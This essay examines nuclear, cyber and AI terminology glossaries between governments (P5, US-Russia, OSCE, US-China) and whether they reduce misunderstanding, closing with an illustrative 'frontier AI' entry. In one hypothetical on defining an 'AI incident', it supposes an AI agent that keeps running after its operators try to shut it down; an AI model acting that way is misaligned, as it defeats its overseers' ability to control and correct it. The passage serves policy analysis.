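The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which diplomats call the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set up a working group on definitions to make their nuclear consultations more efficient, in a conference statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Hoell dates the group to 2012, but the foreword to the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (P5 Working Group on the Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms, 2015) gives 2011. Under Chinese leadership, the group met in Beijing every September from 2012 to 2014, and it published 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian in April 2015. China sent them with a note verbale to that year's NPT review conference on behalf of all five states (United Nations, *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent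 Mission of China*, 2015).

The working group decided by consensus, so any of the five could keep a term out. The section on strategic policy has a single entry, "nuclear parity". It omits deterrence, no-first-use and strategic stability, all of which the American and Chinese scientists had listed seven years earlier. The parity entry requires that two countries' forces "are perceived to be approximately equal" but doesn't specify by whom.

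The P5 began a second phase of work on their glossary in January 2019. According to the P5 Working Group on the Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms' *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), the group met three times in Beijing that year and once in London in February 2020, and finished in 2021. The five governments submitted the glossary as a working paper dated 31 December, the United Nations' *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2021). It has 60 new terms. Three of them concern strategic policy, and these also come close to the disputed issues without addressing them. For example, "nuclear declaratory policy" means what a state announces about its nuclear forces. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is such a policy, but the glossary has no entry for that promise.

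Another new entry defines "positive security assurances", by which a nuclear-weapon state promises to help a country without nuclear weapons if someone attacks or threatens it with them. Neither edition defines negative security assurances, which would restrict the five states themselves by committing them not to use nuclear weapons against such a country. The protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty would require this commitment from all five, but as of 2020 none had signed it, partly because of disputes over how much of the sea the zone covers.

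### What the P5 glossary changed

Before they had finished the glossary, the five governments declared in a joint statement on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website that the work was "increasing mutual understanding". Officials told Hoell that the most valuable part of the glossary is "what is not in it". They said that arguing over terms they could not agree on had taught them how the others think, which helped in other talks.

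However, when Hoell asked the officials for an example of a national position on any disputed term, none could give one. One official explained that too much time had passed since the last meeting, as the P5 had held no formal conference in 2017 or 2018. If the officials learned something from the disputed terms, they apparently didn't keep it in a form they could still use. The parallel glossaries from Brookings and Tsinghua at least record such differences.

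Many governments without nuclear weapons were disappointed. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) reports complaints that the first edition borrowed definitions from existing glossaries and lacked disarmament vocabulary. One critic called it "adding insult to injury", because the P5 were questioning their earlier disarmament commitments at the same time. P5 officials replied that disarmament treaties depend on this kind of technical work, and that adopting an existing definition reaffirms it.

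The complaint about vocabulary was only partly fair, because the first edition does define "nuclear disarmament", both as the process leading to a world without nuclear weapons and as the end state. The second edition adds "nuclear warhead dismantlement" and a chapter of twelve verification terms, such as seals, tags and on-site inspection.

The critics had a stronger case about conduct. By 2019, the P5 were no longer discussing how to verify disarmament, because Russia did not consider it a priority and worried about revealing sensitive information. They agreed on words for verification while cooperation on it had stalled. The first edition has a chapter on producing nuclear material, but negotiations on a treaty to stop producing it for weapons had still not opened in 2020. The 2015 review conference failed to agree on a final document, mainly because of a dispute over a proposed zone free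 of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which better definitions would hardly have settled.

The P5 discussed contested subjects in separate talks on nuclear doctrine. Before a meeting in October 2019, each government sent the others its doctrine, and at the meeting they made short statements and asked each other questions. Officials from all five countries told Hoell and Persbo that these discussions had "immense value", and in 2020 the P5 made them a permanent part of their agenda. This is the clearest change in conduct in the nuclear cases. It came from governments explaining their different positions to one another, and there is no evidence that the glossary caused it.

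### Separate words for safety and security

Nuclear experts also had to deal with the double meaning of 安全, "safety" and "security". The Chinese title of the 2008 glossary translates "nuclear security" as 核安全. The P5 glossary keeps that term for safety and uses 核安保 for security:

| | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 核安全 | 核安保 |
| French | sûreté nucléaire | sécurité nucléaire |
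| Russian | ядерная безопасность | физическая ядерная безопасность |

Russian also has one word for safety and security, безопасность, and the P5 glossary separates them by adding "physical" for security. The glossary may only have recorded a distinction that specialists already made, but AI negotiators could copy it. If the new US-China incident channel had one heading for 安全 (safety) and another for 安保 (security), an official could tell at once whether a message concerned an accident or an attack.

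Consensus among five governments did not guarantee a correct translation. The English entry for "spontaneous fission", in which a nucleus splits without an outside trigger, says the process is otherwise the same as fission caused by a neutron, while the Russian entry says it is completely different. Physicists would not be misled for long, because they could look up the physics elsewhere. A similar mistake in an entry on AGI could mislead readers for much longer, because they would have no settled account to check it against.

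### "Cybersecurity" or "information security"

Western governments generally use "cybersecurity" for protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion and damage. Russia and China have preferred "information security", which can also cover harm from the content of information. In September 2011, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the United Nations a draft code of conduct for information security. Under one provision, states would cooperate in curbing information that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability.

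Suppose a foreign website publishes accurate reports of corruption in a ministry. Nobody has hacked anything, so this is not a cybersecurity incident. The ministry's government could still call the reports a threat to information security and ask the website's host country to take them down. If the host country had promised to cooperate on "information security", it would find that request harder to refuse.

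American diplomats understood the term well enough but objected to it because accepting it could mean accepting a government's right to control what people read. A glossary can make such a dispute visible but cannot settle it. Talks on 人工智能安全 could run into the same dispute, since in Chinese policy 安全 can extend to influence on public opinion.

Russia and the United States had been "unable to establish a common understanding" on most aspects of cybersecurity, according to Gady and Austin in *Russia, The United States, And Cyber Diplomacy*. The EastWest Institute, a think tank, tried to help through a Track II project with Moscow State University's Information Security Institute. The EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity* announced the project's first 20 terms on 27 April 2011. Godwin, Kulpin and colleagues (2014) added 20 more in *Critical Terminology Foundations (updated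 version)*. The EastWest Institute's *Critical Terminology Foundations 2* credits the 2011 report with 40 terms, but that seems to be the total for both reports.

The experts began with terms that contain the word "cyber", as Valery Yaschenko of Moscow State University explained at a meeting in Brussels. This let them make progress before they reached the word "information". They agreed that cyberspace is "an electronic medium" in which people create, send, store, process and delete information, according to Route Fifty's *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011). They defined cybersecurity as the ability of cyberspace to resist threats. This definition covers the security of the medium, so an unwelcome news report that leaves the network intact is not a breach. The Russian experts could accept a definition this close to the Western meaning because they still had the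 term "information security" for everything else.

Karl Rauscher, who led the American side, conceded that the 20 terms might seem "a small step" but called such terms a prerequisite for rules on cyber conflict. FCW's *Translating cyber war into Russian* (2011) quotes a description of the report as a first step towards international agreements. The work that followed defined 20 more terms. Neither government had to adopt any of the terms, and it is hard to identify an official agreement that relied on them.

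### The OSCE's way around the dispute

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including Russia and the United States. The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* lists sixteen voluntary measures that these states adopted to reduce the risk of conflict, eleven in December 2013 and five in March 2016.

In the second decision, the OSCE (2016) avoided both disputed terms and wrote of "security of and in the use of" information and communication technologies. Western diplomats can read "security of" as meaning intact networks, while Russian diplomats can read "in the use of" as including what people publish on them. The phrase is clumsy, but governments signed it, and they might not have if they had needed to define either term first.

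Measure 9 does deal with terminology. As a first step, each state may share a list of its own national terms with explanations. "In the longer term", the states will try to produce a consensus glossary, but more than a decade on, there is little sign of one. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2016) welcomed the voluntary nature of the measures as part of Russia's own approach. Because each state chooses which terms to share, it can easily leave out the contested ones.

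Another of the measures set up a network of contact points, and the OSCE has run a communications check on it. Neither step required a consensus glossary, so Washington and Beijing could staff and test their AI incident channel before they agree on what "incident" means. But such a test only shows that somebody answers, so the first real message could still cause confusion.

### What is different about AI

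Time spent together is one condition that AI experts can reproduce. The American and Chinese nuclear scientists had been meeting for almost two decades, while the P5 officials forgot their disagreements after a two-year gap. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met since 2019, which is a good start.

The P5's timetable would be harder to adopt for AI. Their first edition took almost four years. That was acceptable because terms like "critical mass" meant the same in 2015 as in 2011. If governments had founded a similar working group on AI at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, at that pace it would publish in 2027, and its entry on frontier AI might well describe models no longer in use.

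The P5's agreement on "ICBM launcher" also mattered because their governments owned the launchers and employed the officials who used the term. In AI, companies build the most capable systems and coin many of the terms for them. OpenAI could announce "the AGI era" without asking any government, and delegates who had agreed on a narrower meaning of AGI would still see OpenAI's meaning in the news.

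Nuclear negotiators could often borrow definitions from the International Atomic Energy Agency. One P5 official said these were the easiest to agree on. The closest equivalent in AI is ISO/IEC 22989, but its definition of AGI is so weak that any leading chatbot meets it. A team that followed the nuclear scientists' rule of preferring international documents would have to use that definition.

The largest difference between nuclear and AI terms is in measurement. The P5 glossary expresses radioactivity in becquerels, or disintegrations per second, so two laboratories that distrust each other can measure the same sample and compare results. It notes that critical mass depends on a material's shape, purity, density and surroundings, but physicists know how to account for each. GPT-6 Astra's score on one reasoning test depends heavily on the software around the model, and there is no settled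 rule for which score to report.

Some nuclear terms do rest on convention. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent uranium-235, a threshold that inspectors can check. Compute thresholds for AI are similar, and governments could agree on one without agreeing on what intelligence is. But uranium at 20 percent is no easier to turn into a bomb than it was decades ago, whereas developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation, so a glossary entry with a compute threshold would need to include a date.

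## Whether glossaries reduce misunderstanding, and how they could do it better

It is hard to find anything that governments did differently because of a nuclear or cyber glossary, and the AI glossaries are younger still. Their writers nevertheless expect a benefit. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is meant to give each side "a precise understanding of each other's intended meanings". Before that leads to fewer mistakes, four things have to happen:

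1. The glossary reveals that two sides use a term differently.
2. Negotiators notice the difference.
3. They change their wording, or their position, because of it.
4. They misunderstand each other less often than they otherwise would have.

Comparing the glossaries directly shows differences in how terms are defined. For example, the Brookings and Tsinghua entries on "loss of control" differ on whether the term covers a drone that strays and then returns on command. However, the entries record only what small groups of experts wrote, and an official in either capital may use the term in a third way.

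The claim that people notice these differences is based on accounts from the experts who wrote the entries, who say that comparing definitions taught them how the other side thinks. That is believable, but they had put years into the work and were unlikely to call it useless. They also don't negotiate for their governments. Public accounts of the official talks in 2024 and 2026 don't list definitions among the subjects, so it is unclear whether any delegate had read either glossary.

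There is even less evidence that glossaries led negotiators to change their wording. The closest example comes from cyber policy, where OSCE diplomats avoided both "cybersecurity" and "information security", but they knew about that dispute without a glossary. Misunderstandings in confidential talks are hard to count, and one that neither side notices leaves no record.

A glossary entry prevents an error only if negotiators notice the difference it reveals, act on it, and avoid a mistake as a result. If each step follows from the previous one half the time, the glossary prevents an error for one difference in eight. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that getting busy officials to read ten entries would help more than writing a hundred new ones.

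### Testing whether readers understand more

Published accounts of the US-China, EU-US and P5 glossaries describe how experts chose and discussed terms, but they don't report tests on readers. In *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda for protecting AI systems, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues suggest measuring whether proposed definitions improve comprehension among different audiences. They don't give a study design, but a simple one would work for the US-China glossaries.

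An experiment with 200 junior officials and graduate students, half American and half Chinese, could test whether a glossary reduces misunderstanding. A random half of each nationality would receive the paired entries on "loss of control", and the rest would receive an ordinary bilingual word list. Everyone would then read a short message from the other country, such as "We have lost control of a system near the border", and choose which of four events the sender meant. If the glossary raised the share of correct answers from 50 to 70 percent, an experiment with about 93 people in each condition would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

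Randomly assigning readers to get the glossary or not is better than testing the same readers before and after they see it, because people may do better the second time from practice. The test should also let readers answer "I would ask the sender", which is often the right thing to do. It should record how sure readers are of their answers, because a glossary that made them more confident without making them more accurate would do harm.

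A glossary that doesn't help students in a quiet room probably won't help officials in a crisis.

### How much of the disagreement is verbal

A glossary can only remove disagreements that arise because people use words differently. The best available evidence on how many disagreements are of this kind comes from Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. They read the documents in the original languages, extracted 430 passages and assigned each to one or more categories of risk or governance.

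They then graded how closely the two countries' documents matched in each category. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" meant some overlap with key differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
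| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical solutions such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs such as computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Siddiqui and colleagues sorted American and Chinese passages into a single set of categories and found at least moderate overlap on seven of the eight risks, but on only eight of the thirteen ways to govern AI. Using the same categories for both countries should already remove many differences that are only verbal, so those that remain are more likely to be substantive. More of them concern what to do about AI than what could go wrong with it. American and Chinese experts who seem to disagree about risks may often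 be closer than they sound, but a glossary probably won't help much when they disagree about liability.

"Moderate" can still include large differences. A safety benchmark from CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused on how much AI adds to what someone could already do with the internet. Both governments could truthfully say that they test for chemical risks, yet a model that never printed a prohibited recipe but helped a chemist fix a failed synthesis could pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

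The confusion over "registration" is more purely a matter of wording. Under Biden's order, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. In China, providers must file algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, whatever their size. Two officials who agreed to "exchange registration lists" would receive lists of different things, which they could learn beforehand from a two-line glossary entry.

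The study has important limits. Of its 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents. The main source was Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the researchers graded the overlaps independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not calculate how often they had initially agreed. The documents were also changing. For example, a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but not in a later draft. The weak grade for privacy may also partly reflect the choice of documents, because the study left out China's main law on personal information.

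The study offers little direct guidance on capability terms, because none of its categories concerns what counts as AGI or frontier AI. It also excluded international declarations to see what each country says to its own public, and negotiators may use the same words differently with each other.

Misunderstandings also arise between professions within one country. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarizes a UN webinar on 7 May 2026 at which one panelist contrasted "accuracy" with "predictability". In AI research, accuracy is the share of correct answers on a particular test set. Predictability means that people can anticipate how a weapon will behave in all the circumstances in which they expect to use it. A target recognition model that scores 95 percent on clear photographs could do much worse in fog. An officer who assumes that "95 percent accurate" also applies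 in fog may trust the model too much and leave less time for a human decision. This was the opinion of a panel, not a measurement, but the mistake is specific enough to test.

### Vague wording that lets states agree

Diplomats sometimes need words that each side can read in its own way. In 2019, states discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that human-machine interaction may take various forms. A government that wants a person to approve every strike can accept this wording, as can one satisfied with a trained operator at launch. If someone had insisted on defining the interaction first, the states might not have agreed on any principles.

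Vague wording causes problems when states try to apply it. Richard reports the observation that multilateral talks can produce broad agreement on words but "persistent disagreement on what those words require in practice". Several panelists said this affects how well forces work together and protect civilians in multinational operations. For example, two allies could both promise human control, then discover during a joint mission that only one of them has to wait for approval before each shot.

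A glossary is separate from the treaty, so delegations can sign a treaty that contains a vague phrase and use the glossary to find out how the others read it. Ambiguity is constructive when the parties know it is there, but otherwise it is a misunderstanding that will surface later.

The weakness of this reply is that a published glossary gives critics at home something to quote. An American senator could read out the Chinese definition of a term and ask why the president had signed a text that contains it. The private memos that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams exchanged early in their dialogue avoided that problem, but they helped nobody outside the two teams.

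A vague word may do no harm for years in a statement of principles, but negotiators should define it if it appears in a rule about which incidents to report within hours, even if that takes another round of talks.

### Who gains from a definition

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that warnings about AI have not produced cooperation because countries now compete to define the risk. Anyone can measure a nuclear weapon's blast yield, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines, so each party picks the definition that suits it. In Dong's account, the United States emphasizes "existential risks" from "frontier models", which draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners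 in controlling it. Europe prefers "trustworthy AI", which suits its experience in regulation. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance.

Some evidence fits this view. On 29 September 2026, the White House obtained a voluntary safety agreement called the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The companies that build frontier models were therefore the government's partners in making them safe, but that would also be true if "frontier" were just a good description of where the danger lies. A term that benefits someone can still be accurate, and Dong accepts that technical research and practical safeguards matter however people define the risk.

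Dong's description of the United States was also becoming outdated when it appeared. Siddiqui and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Trump administration was avoiding the word "safety".

Coining a term does not guarantee influence either. President Trump is still promoting "super intelligence", and in early December called it "a much more accurate term", according to Giella. China's state news agency kept the ordinary word for AI in its account of the September summit. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that the new name does nothing about the technology's economic problems, such as heavy investment that has brought little productivity gain outside the information technology sector.

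Dong's argument is stronger against joint definitions than against parallel ones, in which neither side can present its wording as the consensus. Dong recommends managing different views of risk instead of seeking a single framework, which is roughly what a parallel glossary does.

Whoever chooses the terms still has some power, because the other side may have to define terms it doesn't use, as the Chinese experts did with "chain of command". One remedy is for each team to propose half of the terms.

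### Old definitions and false confidence

Definitions go out of date, as the ISO vocabulary did once ChatGPT appeared. Updating entries more often would help, but a treaty would then have to cite the dated version of an entry, just as it would have to specify the version of a capability test. Otherwise an edit to the glossary could change a government's obligations without anyone signing a new agreement.

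Shared definitions can also create false confidence, which is harder to fix. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that an "AI incident" includes any agent that keeps running after its operators try to shut it down. An American company then has such an incident during tense trade talks, and Washington keeps quiet. Beijing concludes that nothing happened. If the two sides had never defined the term, Beijing might have trusted the silence less.

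A definition still helps a little in such a case. If the incident becomes public, Washington can't claim it understood the term differently, so Beijing learns that Washington hid the incident deliberately. This might discourage some concealment, but only if governments expect such incidents to come out. An agreement that depends on honest reports also needs a way to check them, which better wording can't provide.

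The UN panel described a similar gap between buyers and sellers of military AI. One panelist argued that companies attach caveats to their evaluations that leave the armed forces responsible for how a system is used, while policymakers may assume that engineers have already built legal and ethical considerations into it. Both sides may use "evaluated" correctly and still be wrong about what the other has done. A procurement contract that specifies who must check what would prevent this misunderstanding better than a glossary entry.

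### The AI security agenda of July 2026

Gekker and colleagues based their agenda on a workshop and interviews with senior experts. Fourteen participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. A standard taxonomy of terms ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. These experts therefore seem to have considered better terminology worth the modest effort it would take, but not urgent, and the evidence roughly supports that view.

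The main proposal is a living glossary, similar to Wikipedia, with definitions, usage examples, common confusions and cross-references. If a term has several definitions, its entry would list them all and explain where each applies. For instance, "AI security" can refer either to protecting AI systems from hackers or to the effects of advanced AI on national security.

A glossary that anyone can edit would have trouble with contested terms. Employees of a company that had just announced AGI would have a reason to loosen the definition, and rivals would have a reason to tighten it again. A safer glossary for talks between states would borrow from the Brookings and Tsinghua teams and give each side a column that only it can edit.

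The proposed workshops would bring together researchers in machine learning security, AI safety, alignment, trustworthy AI and AI ethics. Participants would publish what they agreed on and where they still differed. Surveys would ask researchers, officials and people in industry how they use the main terms now. A survey could ask respondents to classify examples as well as define terms, since many people can say whether a particular model is "frontier AI" more easily than they can define the term. A term would not need a workshop if nine in ten engineers and diplomats gave the same answers about it.

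Gekker and colleagues also want people to look for ambiguous terms in existing and proposed AI laws and raise them with legislative staff. They call for guides for policymakers and journalists as well. They advise against standardizing too early and recommend focusing on confusions that have real consequences. Their most useful advice is probably to separate disagreements that clearer definitions can resolve from those that reflect different assumptions or goals. Glossary writers could note in each entry which kind of disagreement it involves.

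None of the terminology projects deals with translation. Two English-speaking groups could agree on what "control" means and still leave a Chinese interpreter to choose between several words for it. An international version of these projects would need interpreters in the workshops and comprehension tests in each language.

The other difficulty is maintenance. Nobody maintained the EU-US terminology after the two governments stopped meeting, and even a glossary meant to be updated regularly becomes outdated without an editor. A university or institute could pay one editor for years for less than a single summit costs, but funders tend to prefer new projects to maintaining old ones.

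### Common terms for military AI

In *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, Warner and Romansky (2026) called in October for a common way to talk about military AI across armed services, agencies and countries. They argue that missing definitions and unreliable data hinder the governance of military AI more than advanced weapons do. This is a judgment rather than a finding, but they are right to treat definitions and data together. They favor shared databases, such as AIMID, alongside common terms.

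Shared definitions and databases of AI systems depend on each other. If one defense ministry counts software that suggests targets as an autonomous weapon and another counts only weapons that fire by themselves, nobody can compare their totals. A database can also expose a bad definition. If officers from two countries sort fifty real systems and disagree about twenty, the definition needs work, and those twenty cases show where it is unclear.

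The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI already included standard definitions as a task, which CSET described as a foundation for applying the department's principles from development to operations. Executives writing in War on the Rocks say defense companies still use "autonomy" for anything from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent machine. They want shared definitions too, and acknowledge that they have a commercial interest in selling autonomous systems to the military. Rival states should expect slow progress if one ministry and its suppliers find it hard to agree on definitions.

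Panelists at the UN webinar suggested breaking broad concepts down by function, domain and scale. Overseeing one drone that photographs a road has little in common with overseeing a thousand drones that choose targets, so a single definition of "human oversight" would be too strict for the first or too loose for the second. One panelist also wanted to connect existing forums rather than create new ones that would explain the same terms again.

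*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) goes further and urges researchers, developers and policymakers to specify which systems they mean. Negotiators could often do this, for example by writing "software that recommends targets to a commander", which needs much less explanation than "military AI". But an agreement meant to last ten years has to cover systems that nobody has built yet, and it needs a general term for those.

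### An illustrative entry for "frontier AI"

The entry below is an illustration, which no government or dialogue has adopted. It records competing definitions, as the living glossary does, and adds a test and some difficult cases, which negotiators need.

| | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Chinese term | 前沿人工智能 (*qianyan rengong zhineng*). 前沿 means the leading edge of any field, so readers may think of cutting-edge research in general, such as brain-inspired computing. |
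| Status | No agreed definition. |
| Source of disagreement | Partly verbal, because some definitions compare models and others count computation. Partly a conflict of interests, because the definition decides which companies have duties. |
| Safer wording | State the measure and the date, for example "models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 1 December 2026". |
| Date of entry | 5 December 2026 |
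| Next review | 1 February 2027, a month after California's first recommendation on its definition is due. |

The entry then lists three definitions and the test that each implies:

| | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | General-purpose models, and some narrow AI, with capabilities that match or exceed those of today's most advanced models | Compare the model with the leading ones on a stated day |
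| California's SB 53, 2025 | Foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Count the operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Gekker and colleagues, 2026 | The most capable general-purpose systems "at or near the leading edge" | Compare the model with the leading ones and judge how near is near enough |

Finally, it applies the definitions to borderline cases. The answers under the Bletchley Declaration assume that "today" means the day of reading.

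| Hypothetical case | Bletchley | SB 53 | Gekker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations two years ago, now far behind its rivals | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations that equals the best because its developers used better methods | Yes | No | Yes |
| A system that only designs toxins, with harmful capabilities equal to those of the leading models | Yes | No | No |

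If an American delegate proposed that each side notify the other before releasing frontier AI, a Chinese delegate with this entry could ask about the second chatbot. That chatbot may well resemble a model from a Chinese company that is short of chips. The company could release such a model without notice under SB 53's definition, but not under the other two. The delegates might not agree on which models the rule should cover, but both would know that this was what they were arguing about.

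The entry is also easy to test. Researchers could give one group of readers only the definitions and another the whole entry, including the borderline cases, then ask both groups to classify five new models. If readers in the second group agree with one another more often, the borderline cases are worth writing.
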